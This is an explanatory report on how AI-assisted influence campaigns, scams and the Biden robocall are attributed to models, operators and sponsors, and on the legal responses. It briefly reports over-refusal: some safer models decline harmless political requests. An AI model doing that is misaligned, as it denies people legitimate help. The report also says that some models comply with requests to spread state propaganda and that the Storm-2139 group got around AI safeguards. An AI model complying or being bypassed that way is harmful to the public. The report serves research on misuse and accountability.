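Operators could also put a false date on an article. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it made this argument about texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy at identifying the source of the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

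The dates seldom seem to have caused these errors, though. The researchers took 190 dated documents and changed every year to 2026. Opus 5.5 and two other leading closed models each changed at most four verdicts on the prose or on the ideas, no more than when they ran the same prompt again. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, changed 30 verdicts on who had supplied the ideas, 29 of them from human to AI. An old date might therefore help to disguise AI text from a weaker detector.

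### The lack of ground truth

Researchers can measure how often a style detector is wrong because they know which model wrote each test article, but investigators of real campaigns can seldom check their attributions. Few operators confess, few cases reach a court, and leaks, such as the documents about John Mark Dougan's AI server, are rare and open to dispute. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents, much as the ChatGPT user later described, but the accusation alone doesn't prove they did it.

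Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often OpenAI or Anthropic names the wrong operator, or check whether the campaigns that OpenAI calls "likely" Russian are Russian more often than not. The correction in "Stop News" was possible because outsiders could examine the British websites. If OpenAI had misread its own logs, outsiders would have had nothing to examine, so the small number of known errors is poor evidence of accuracy.

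As with Politology, two companies may rely on the same evidence. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-speaking users whose activity overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix on attacks against diplomatic missions in South Korea. The users' language, time zones and interests fitted what security researchers know about North Korean hackers. OpenAI reported the overlap but said it could not make an attribution independently. If it had named North Korea because of Trellix's work, readers might have mistaken a single attribution for two independent ones.

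### How far the evidence goes in "Tech and Tariffs"

A careful report states its confidence in each link of an attribution separately. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) does this for a group of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. The users generated short comments and political cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy, and OpenAI found the material on X accounts that were likely fake. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments.

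The users' vocabulary suggested a connection with China's public security system. For example, they asked for assessments of the risk to public opinion from protests, school bullying and incidents involving the police. OpenAI concluded that the users were likely supporting the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. It could not name their institution, and a contractor writing for the police might use the same vocabulary as a police employee.

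OpenAI then considered a second set of X accounts, which had claimed since late 2025 that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so output matching could not help with attribution. But these accounts repeatedly interacted with the first set and reposted a comment the ChatGPT users had generated. Accounts from both sets also once quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other.

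OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the post, and all of them appeared to be fake. They were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them all independently of OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI judged that the two sets were likely part of the same network. Its own reputation was at stake, since it was attributing false claims about its product to a foreign influence operation. The suspensions are useful evidence because another company made them, but they support the finding that the accounts were fake more than the finding that one group ran them all.

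The last link was to an earlier operation, "Nine—emdash Line". An X account that had posted one of the generated cartoons also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that accounts from the earlier operation had shared. OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection between the two operations".

The likelihood ratio helps explain why. An account run by the same people would be much more likely than an ordinary X user to share those images, but a separate Chinese operation might share them too. OpenAI had noted in 2025 that operations of Chinese origin tend to reuse hashtags, images and videos from earlier ones. A video of Marcos supposedly taking drugs had also already spread widely enough for the Philippine government to denounce it as fake. The shared images are therefore reasonable evidence that the account belonged to the wider Chinese effort,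 but weak evidence that the same people ran both operations.

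## Who is able to attribute, and who checks their findings?

When OpenAI looked for a link between "Tech and Tariffs" and "Nine—emdash Line", it could read the ChatGPT users' prompts but could see only what was public on X. X could have checked whether the same people logged in to both sets of accounts, but it had no record of the prompts. Most campaigns similarly leave evidence with several organisations, few of which have to show it to anyone else.

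| Party | What it can see | What it can establish alone | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Prompts, outputs, account details | Exact model and account; sometimes the operator | Who controlled the profiles that published the text |
| Social platform | Logins, sign-up details, advertising payments | Which profiles belong together; sometimes the operator | The model |
| Security company | Domains, servers, its customers' networks | Shared infrastructure; sometimes the operator | Prompts and platform logins |
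| Government agency | Intelligence, and records it can demand by law | Operator and sponsor, if it gives the case priority | The model, unless a provider supplies logs |
| Academics | Public posts, and data that platforms release | AI or human; the lab, if it is a large one | Nearly all private records |
| Journalists | Public records, sources, leaked documents | Operator; occasionally the sponsor | Most technical records |

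Two parties can often establish together what neither could alone. In the wind farm example, Lab A might see that one customer generated all fifty comments, while X sees that all fifty accounts logged in from one office. If the customer used the same email address for both services, the two companies could show that whoever generated the comments also posted them. Neither company would have a record of the energy company's payment, which would have to come from a bank, a police search or an employee willing to talk.

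Investigators may not have long to compare records. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the companies' policies in May 2026 and found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs of API use for 30 days by default. Google's cloud service for AI developers keeps prompts for 90 days if a classifier flags them as suspicious, and Anthropic's privacy policy sets no explicit time limit. When a journalist uncovers a year-old campaign, the relevant API logs could easily have been deleted.

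### How findings travel

Much of the sharing is bilateral. Meta tipped off OpenAI about "No Bell", and two of Anthropic's nine influence cases began with outside tips. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company shares what it learns with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public "when relevant", so Anthropic decides when to share.

The public usually gets less information than the partners do. For LKM's fake news sites, Anthropic published a sample of the roughly 70 outlets and said the full list was available separately. In the dating-app case, it published domains, a network address and some app names, but gave the identities of the apps' publishers only to Apple and Google. A reporter could use the public list to find the apps, but not to learn who was collecting the money.

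Details like these, known as indicators, let outsiders confirm that a network exists and that its sites share a server, but not that Claude wrote the articles.

Industry bodies play a smaller part. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but it concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a sharing centre for AI developers and the companies that run their data centres. Government agencies would contribute attacker profiles and attribution analysis, and companies would contribute incident reports and early warnings. The proposal is mainly about protecting AI development from sabotage, so the centre might not prioritise propaganda.

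### Which companies publish misuse reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly publish cases of people misusing their models. Most other large developers apparently do not.

| Developer | Public reporting as of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A series since February 2024, with at least five reports in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026 |
| Google | Regular reports by its threat intelligence group, which cover Gemini |
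| Meta | Reports on deceptive accounts on its social networks; apparently no series on Llama |
| xAI | A risk framework; apparently no series of cases |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax | Apparently no series of cases |

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets out how the company plans to handle serious risks from models such as Grok. A framework of this kind describes policy, so it can't tell an investigator whether propagandists have used Grok.

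Developers of open-weight models can't report on use they don't see. They could still describe their precautions, but few do. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) examined the technical reports for ten open-weight video models and found very little about preventing sexual deepfakes. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

A developer's silence is poor evidence that nobody misuses its models. Anthropic saw some requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers only because the two companies secretly forwarded them to Claude. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, believed that Moonshot's Kimi was analysing camera footage of a targeted person. Engineers building a system for a Chinese city's police thought they were using DeepSeek. Moonshot and DeepSeek might not regard these surveillance cases as misuse, but the cases show that outsiders may not learn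 of such uses when a service's owner publishes nothing.

Enforcement can also move misuse to where AI companies can't see it. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic's Jacob Klein says some users switched to open models because its safeguards created too much friction. Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally with other models. So a count of published cases mostly measures which companies look for misuse and report it. ChatGPT appears in so many of them partly because OpenAI has been publishing cases for longer than its rivals.

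### OpenAI and the data centres

Providers choose which cases to publish, and some of those cases affect their business. On 10 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, that were generating complaints about American data centres. OpenAI depends on data centres, and 71% of Americans polled by Gallup opposed building them in their communities, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story.

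The timing was also awkward because, five days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported that industry groups blamed China for large numbers of bot-driven posts. Critics of data centres replied that the industry was using China as a bogeyman.

OpenAI called the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote prompts in simplified Chinese and asked for short English comments and comic strips. Many were about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand is high. The operators took their facts from a legitimate regional newspaper and argued that households were paying for AI's electricity. Accounts that were likely fake then posted the results on X with links to real news stories. They used hashtags such as #capacityauction and even #datacentersuccess, although the campaign opposed data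 centers.

OpenAI published screenshots of some of these posts. It also judged that the operators likely worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. This judgement is much harder to check because it depends on prompts and work documents that OpenAI describes but does not reproduce.

OpenAI's interest shows more in its framing than in its findings. It called data centres "a foundation of US technological leadership", and described the accounts as "claiming" that data centres raised electricity prices. TechSpot objected to the word "claiming" because Bloomberg had found that prices near data centres had risen by as much as 267%. But OpenAI reported that the campaign had no meaningful reach, which doesn't help anyone who wants to blame China for opposition to data centres. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that the debate already existed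 and that "we didn't see any signs that they succeeded".

Outside researchers found little sign of a larger campaign. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* quotes Graphika, a company that had tracked the subject across several platforms for a year and had seen no organised foreign operation, with two possible exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, whose operators may simply have wanted advertising money. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that his team had not found much either, and that China's bots were hardly posting about the topic.

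This evidence is consistent with OpenAI's findings, since outside researchers could easily miss a small network that nobody was reading. But it contradicts the politicians and investors who were already claiming that China created the opposition to data centres. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on public opinion about data centres.

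Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. He said his team had studied "IP addresses". Both denied it, and NPR found that one of them had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary did not answer NPR's requests for comment.

OpenAI was both the investigator and a target in "Tech and Tariffs", the other campaign in the same report. OpenAI compares this campaign to Chinese attacks in 2022 on mining companies such as Lynas Rare Earths. The security company Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute identified those attacks, and neither was the target, which is a better arrangement for readers.

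### The Acutus case

Two months before the data-centre report, OpenAI's name came up in someone else's investigation. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) examined The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous American site that had published 94 articles in under four months. A "reporter" named Michael Chen had emailed an advocacy group for comment on an AI bill and offered only a written interview, but Johnston could find no such journalist.

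The detector Pangram classified 69% of the articles as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's own code, which any visitor could read, was better evidence. It contained suggested questions for an "AI interviewer" and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". The site also exposed its editing records. Typically, 44 seconds passed between the first and last correction to an article, and the site published it 10 seconds later. An automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway.

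Johnston then tried to identify the operator. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Acutus quoted Hynes in one article, and its coverage often suited Novus's clients. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes Novus a plausible operator.

The evidence about a sponsor is much weaker. Novus's listed clients include Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on political campaigning). According to Johnston, most of the fund's money came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm a16z. These links show a possible route for money but are not evidence of a payment for Acutus. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, and a firm with clients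 in pharmaceuticals and property could have run the site for several of its clients. Johnston hedges the claim with "if I'm right", although the headline calls the fund "OpenAI's super PAC".

Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Leading the Future distanced themselves from the site, which had stopped publishing. Their more detailed denials are about money and control in general. In Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, a spokesperson for Leading the Future says the fund never received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI says its political chief, Chris Lehane, advised the fund when it was starting but is no longer involved. Obsolete quotes an OpenAI statement that it has no corporate affiliation with the fund. Brockman's own donations are compatible with all these statements.

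Johnston isn't neutral either, and describes being targeted by an anonymous X account run by the same political network. But anyone could check Johnston's claims about the code and the detector results by inspecting the same pages and running the same test, whereas readers have to trust OpenAI about the Chinese accounts.

Johnston also skipped several levels of attribution, going from whether AI or a human wrote the articles straight to who the operator was. The evidence doesn't show which lab's model wrote them, though Johnston wonders whether it was OpenAI's. OpenAI could search its logs for the 94 articles but has apparently not published an answer.

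Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest when it accuses Chinese competitors of distilling Claude. Outsiders can check part of that accusation, and Desai and colleagues gave it some support when they found that Kimi K3's style had moved closer to Claude's. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's figure of more than 23 million exchanges with Moonshot in three months, because only Anthropic and Moonshot could have the records.

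### What providers hold back

The best-known complaint about missing evidence concerns hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed a campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic said it had high confidence in the attribution and that the group had targeted about 30 organisations, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025). China denied involvement. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for containing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders look for in their own networks.

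That criticism seems fair. Without such traces, another company could not check whether it had seen the same hackers, and Anthropic did not name the victims. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives indicators for many cases, so others can check more of the infrastructure, but the reasons for naming a particular government or company still often depend on private records.

Providers have reasons to hold details back. In the dating-app case, Anthropic limited its public list to infrastructure it believed the operators controlled, which reduced the risk of other companies blocking an innocent business. It also published only a small sample of the techniques that Chinese labs used to extract Claude's reasoning. A full list would have helped imitators. Some operators also learn from these reports, as VIGINUM saw with Storm-1516.

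These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons for refusing to show the evidence to a few outsiders who agree to keep it confidential.

### The privacy of prompts

Providers attribute campaigns by reading what people type, and many of those people have done nothing wrong. The dating-app studio's customers did not know that they were talking to Claude or that Anthropic might read the conversations, and some disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded requests that included company secrets and working passwords from customers who had never chosen to use Anthropic's service.

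Providers' limits on their own access to customer data can also limit attribution. OpenAI protects ordinary API customers by deleting their prompts after 30 days by default. It also offers "zero data retention" to some customers who apply and accept extra conditions. If an operator gained access through one of those customers, OpenAI might have no log to search.

Giving governments a general right to search prompts would create another danger, because some governments run these campaigns themselves. The Chinese police unit that harassed dissidents, for example, could use that right to search dissidents' chatbot logs.

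AI companies decide largely on their own whom to investigate and what counts as manipulation. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, that these companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. This matters especially for political speech, where a provider has to distinguish a paid campaign from a volunteer who uses ChatGPT to write about an election.

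### Fewer people outside to check

Some of the people best placed to check providers' findings have lost their jobs or their data. In February 2025, Pam Bondi, then US attorney general, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, citing other priorities and the risk of "weaponization". In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation and accused it of censoring Americans. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

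The need for such work remained. In June 2026, the Republican chairman of a House committee asked the FBI's director and two presidential advisers whether the government had evidence of Chinese influence in the data-centre debate. The FBI task force that might have answered had been disbanded 16 months earlier.

Researchers also have less access to platform data than they used to. X ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which let journalists and academics track posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open mainly to approved academic and non-profit researchers, so most newsrooms can't use it.

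The EU has moved in the other direction. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualifying researchers study public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers can also ask a national regulator to approve access to non-public data for studies of systemic risks, such as threats to elections. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

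These rights could help researchers establish which profiles belong to one network, but because access requires approval, they are more useful for studying a past election than for investigating a live campaign. They would cover a chatbot's logs only if the Commission designated the chatbot as a very large platform or search engine, and even then a researcher would have to justify seeing private conversations.

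### Independent audits

An audit could test providers' findings without publishing anyone's prompts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside assessments of AI companies' safety and security. In its "low-tech pathway", auditors bound by a duty of confidentiality work inside the company's secure environment, on company devices or in a controlled room.

The proposal covers much more than attribution, but its methods would suit attribution. Auditors could randomly sample a provider's closed investigations, including unpublished ones. Two teams could separately read the same files and grade how likely it is that, say, a Chinese contractor ran the accounts. If the teams often disagreed with each other or with the provider, readers would have reason to discount the provider's confidence grades. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls agreement among such grades inter-rater reliability.

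Auditors could find out whether the evidence exists, whether the conclusion follows from it, and whether the company had shelved cases that would embarrass it or its allies, though they too could not calculate a true error rate.

In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation". *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites it, along with an October Reuters story about a fight over how much of such reviews the public would see. For attribution, if auditors published only their overall results, readers could judge how far to trust a word like "likely" and the prompts could stay private.

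## What can be done once a campaign has been attributed?

Each response to a campaign needs a different level of attribution, and most don't depend on which model was used. Suppose Lab A and X together establish that a marketing firm wrote the fifty comments against the wind farm. Lab A can close the firm's account and X can remove the fifty profiles, but a prosecutor would need a named person and a law that person had broken.

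| Response | What someone has to establish | Does the model matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The account | Yes; only the model's provider or host can impose it |
| Platform takedown | Which profiles or sites belong together | No |
| Warning to victims | How the scheme works and, ideally, who its targets are | No |
| Civil suit | The operator, though a case can begin before anyone knows the names | Only if misuse of the model is the complaint |
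| Sanctions | The operator or sponsor, to a government's satisfaction | No |
| Prosecution | A named person's guilt, beyond reasonable doubt | Rarely |
| Claim against the developer | The lab, its fault, and a loss that the fault caused | Yes |

### Bans, takedowns and warnings

A provider can ban an account for breaking its terms of use without knowing who owns the account. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, and it never named many of their operators. Social platforms can also remove profiles without knowing what wrote the posts.

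Removing a scammer's account doesn't necessarily help people who already trust the scammer. After WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups that had contacted one of OpenAI's investigators, the scammers began writing messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported the groups. Someone who had only seen a group disappear might well believe this claim. A direct warning to the targets would be harder for the scammers to explain away, but OpenAI may not know who the targets are. WhatsApp has their phone numbers but can't see the scammers' prompts.

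People can also ask a chatbot whether a message is a scam. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it. OpenAI did not explain the estimate and can count only the scammers it recognises, so the true ratio may be lower.

### Do bans work?

Bans often fail to stop an operator for good. "Stop News" came back to ChatGPT, the actor behind "A2Z" turned up on Claude, and one man in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI says large scam centres very often respond to a ban by trying to start again with a few changes.

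"Stop News" did change its behaviour, however. In 2024 it had generated an unusual number of images with OpenAI's models. After OpenAI and Meta exposed it, it rarely asked ChatGPT for images, and the French agency VIGINUM observed that its use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically". VIGINUM's observation matters because OpenAI's logs alone couldn't show whether the operators had switched to another company's image generator. But the operation was also turning to short videos at the time, so it may have cut back on images for reasons unrelated to the exposure.

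The campaign's audience was small. By August 2025 its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets. Fifty videos on a related YouTube channel had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them more widely. These figures suggest there was little influence for a ban to prevent, so they aren't evidence that the ban worked.

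A banned operator can also switch to a model that refuses less often. When Quelle and colleagues prompted models to promote claims from state-backed outlets in July 2026, Anthropic's models complied 9% to 13% of the time. Mistral's models all complied more than 87% of the time, including the smallest, which has three billion parameters. The researchers used only four fairly simple prompts, so a determined operator could probably get the stricter models to comply more often.

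Nobody can see which operators gave up after a ban and which moved to a private server and avoided attention. Providers could measure part of the effect of bans by pooling identifiers and counting how many banned operators reappear at any provider within a set period, such as six months. They have apparently not published such a count.

Banning an operator also makes the operator harder to investigate, because the provider can no longer see what the operator is doing. A provider that waited could learn more about the sponsor, but it would be helping the campaign in the meantime.

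### Storm-2139 and suits against unknown defendants

A company can sue people before it knows who they are, and the suit may help identify them. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified "John Does" in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the group, which the company calls Storm-2139. Its members used customer credentials exposed online to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They got around the safeguards and resold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities.

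Propagandists and scammers also buy stolen access, and a provider could use the same legal tools against their suppliers, even though this case involved neither propaganda nor fraud against the people who saw the images.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. When the filings became public in January 2025, people in the group's channels speculated about who the "John Does" were. Some posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others, including suspected members, emailed the lawyers to blame somebody else. Such tips are useful as leads, but they are poor evidence because the senders had an obvious reason to shift the blame.

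In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere.

The main public outcome so far is the disruption. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, says that seizing the group's domains cut off its income. The entry mentions no judgment, damages or arrests, though entries for some other cases do. In February 2026, for example, an Egyptian court gave prison sentences of two to three years to members of a group that had sold phishing kits. Microsoft had seized 240 of that group's domains in 2024.

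RedVDS is much closer to the frauds described earlier than the other cases on the list. It rented cheap virtual computers to criminals, who used generative AI to choose targets and impersonate people. Microsoft links the service to about $70 million in reported losses in the United States since March 2025. In January 2026, Microsoft took down the service's marketplace with help from law enforcement in several countries. It did not need to establish which models the criminals had used to do this.

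### Sanctions on the people behind CopyCop

Governments can impose sanctions without a trial, which makes them useful against people who live where they can't be arrested. When the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE) and its director, Valery Korovin, in December 2024, it said that the GRU had helped pay for the group's private AI server and for a network of at least 100 websites. The Treasury did not name an AI model, and it did not legally need to do so to impose the sanctions.

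The EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan himself on 15 December 2025 for his part in running CopyCop. Such sanctions freeze a person's assets, bar them from travelling to the EU and forbid people and companies there to provide them with money. The American measures block property under US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to do business with the people listed. They remain in force until the Treasury lifts them, whereas the EU must renew its measures periodically.

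An asset freeze may have little effect on a man who lives in Moscow and gets his funding from Russia. Sanctions could affect his suppliers more. CopyCop used American companies such as Linode and Cloudflare, and an American company that serves a sanctioned organisation risks a penalty. The operators can respond by hiding their identity from suppliers, as they already did with throwaway email addresses.

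The sanctions have not stopped the wider operation. Researchers still considered Storm-1516 one of the most active Russian operations in July 2026, about a year and a half after the American sanctions. It might have been larger without them, but there is no good way to tell.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The most complete chain of evidence linking AI output to the person responsible comes from a domestic case. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, urging them to "save your vote" for November. Investigators traced the call in two ways, from its audio and from telephone records.

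Pindrop, a company that sells detection of fake voices, took the first route. Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, describes the analysis:

1. Software removed silence, noise and music from the 39-second recording and reduced its quality to that of a phone line.
2. It divided the audio into 155 segments of a quarter of a second and scored each for signs of synthetic speech. The scores indicated a fake voice from about two seconds in until the end.
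3. A neural network turned the recording's features into a "fakeprint", a list of numbers that represents the traces left by a speech generator.
4. Pindrop compared the fakeprint with those of 122 speech generators.

The analysis concluded with "99% likelihood" that the voice came from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, or from a system with similar components. The second possibility limits the attribution because different systems can produce similar audio, just as a model trained on Claude's output can sound like Claude.

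ElevenLabs' own detector was less reliable. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), three reporters at Bloomberg, gave it the recording they had received from the state's attorney general, and it returned a 2% likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs. On a version that Pindrop had cleaned, it returned 84%. ElevenLabs designed the detector for original files, which no outsider had. An investigator who stopped at the first result would have wrongly ruled out ElevenLabs.

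Account records could identify who made the recording. A person familiar with the case told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs had traced the recording to its creator and suspended the account. ElevenLabs required a credit card to clone a voice, so it probably had the creator's payment details, but it was unclear whether it had given them to the authorities.

The second route led further. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, investigated with state and federal partners and published the findings in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier for some of the calls. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which named a related company, Voice Broadcasting. Voice Broadcasting's client was Steve Kramer, a political consultant.

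The remaining details came from emails, payment records and an interview with Kramer. He had written the script and sent it to an acquaintance, a street magician, who made the recording with ElevenLabs. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer then chose a false number to appear on voters' phones, one associated with the treasurer of a group asking people to write in Biden's name. By 7:12 that evening, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls.

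The ElevenLabs account would have led investigators to the magician, who could have named Kramer. The phone records led directly to Kramer and would have done so even if a human impressionist had recorded the message. The FCC cited Pindrop's analysis when it described how the magician made the recording, but it fined Kramer for the false caller ID.

Kramer seems to have acted without a sponsor. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but the Phillips campaign denied any involvement. Kramer said he wanted to warn people about AI.

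### What happened to those responsible

| Proceeding | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | The recording's creator | ElevenLabs suspended the account in January 2024 |
| FCC enforcement | Lingo Telecom | $1 million settlement in August 2024 |
| FCC enforcement | Kramer | $6 million fine in September 2024; he was refusing to pay in December 2025 |
| State prosecution | Kramer | Acquitted on all 22 counts in June 2025 |
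| Voters' civil suit | Lingo Telecom | Settled; both sides agreed to dismiss the claims in March 2025 |
| Voters' civil suit | Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting | Court approved a settlement in May 2025 |
| Voters' civil suit | Kramer | Ordered in November 2025 to pay $22,500 and not to repeat the conduct; he said he would not pay |

The prosecution failed even though Kramer had admitted organising the calls. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that he faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. According to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025), he argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The state had held it in defiance of the Democratic National Committee,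 and Biden was not on the ballot. Neither report gives the jurors' reasons, but they are very unlikely to have doubted that Kramer was responsible.

The League of Women Voters and three people who received the call had more success in civil court. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire explained in its *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that the acquittal did not block their claims, because these rested on different laws and needed a lower standard of proof. Kramer never appeared, so the court took the factual allegations against him as true. Federal law on automated calls gave each voter $500, and two state election laws gave each another $2,000. The court tripled each voter's total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly.

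The court rejected the League of Women Voters' proposed injunction, partly because an order that merely tells someone to obey the law is too vague. According to the League, the final injunction bars Kramer from deceptive robocalls that intimidate voters and from AI-generated political robocalls that misrepresent their source.

Kramer isn't breaking the law merely by refusing to pay the FCC's fine. The Department of Justice (2026) told the Supreme Court that anyone the FCC fines may lawfully refuse to pay, and that if the government then sues, they can demand a jury trial. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the court upheld this system by eight votes to one in June 2026. To collect the $6 million, the government may therefore have to persuade a second jury.

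Lingo's settlement was the largest payment anyone agreed to make, though the FCC had first sought $2 million (WBUR, 2024). Phone companies with licences and customers in the United States have more to lose than Kramer does by ignoring the regulator.

Prosecutors also need a defendant they can bring to court. Kramer lived in New Orleans, but most of the operators in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports appear to live in countries unlikely to extradite them.

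### Why the developer isn't automatically responsible

ElevenLabs' software produced the voice, but the company was not a defendant in any of these proceedings. Someone suing it for negligence in an American court would generally have to show that it had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure had caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

Foreseeability is probably the easiest part. By January 2024, any company selling cloned voices could expect someone to imitate a president. ElevenLabs had a rule about cloning public figures, which allowed it if listeners would clearly recognise the result as humour or mockery.

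Whether its safeguards were reasonable is harder to decide. It required a credit card for voice cloning, and five of its 40 staff handled moderation. Soon after the robocall it began to block clones of candidates in major American and British elections, so a stronger safeguard was evidently possible. (American courts don't generally accept a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence, since that would discourage companies from making any.)

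For text models, someone suing could cite Quelle and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 44.5% of requests to promote harmful claims, compared with 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This suggests that OpenAI could have made its model stricter. OpenAI could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol never made a claim worse and often toned it down. The researchers also found that many of the safer models scored well partly by refusing harmless political requests, so a stricter model would be less useful to honest campaigners.

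The operator's own act makes it harder to show that the developer caused the harm. Kramer wrote the script, chose the false number and ordered the calls. One person's deliberate wrong can relieve another of liability for carelessly making it possible, but this is less likely if the other's conduct was careless because it risked exactly that wrong. A developer could also argue that if its model had refused, the operator would have used a different one, which is plausible because switching is easy.

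Lingo did not write or record the message either, but American carriers have a specific legal duty to certify whether a caller is entitled to use the number displayed. The FCC accused Lingo of certifying these calls wrongly, and the settlement also required it to verify its customers' identities more carefully. AI developers have few duties as specific as these.

### The law in December 2026

| Question | United States | European Union |
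|---|---|---|
| Can a victim sue the developer? | Mainly under state negligence and product liability law | New product liability rules cover software, but not purely financial losses |
| Does the developer have to report misuse? | California requires reports of certain grave incidents | Developers of the most capable models have to report serious incidents |
| Does a provider have to verify its customers' identities? | Apparently no general rule for AI models | Apparently no general rule for AI models |

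The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the company was negligent. The damage can include death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of property or data. A romance scam victim might therefore claim for a resulting illness but not for lost savings alone, and a voter misled by propaganda would have no obvious claim. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

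In the United States, developers may argue that their models' output is covered by Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what other people publish. The argument is weaker for text that the company's own model wrote than for a customer's post, and the law was not written with such models in mind. The rules for people who run these campaigns are clearer. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that cloned voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them.

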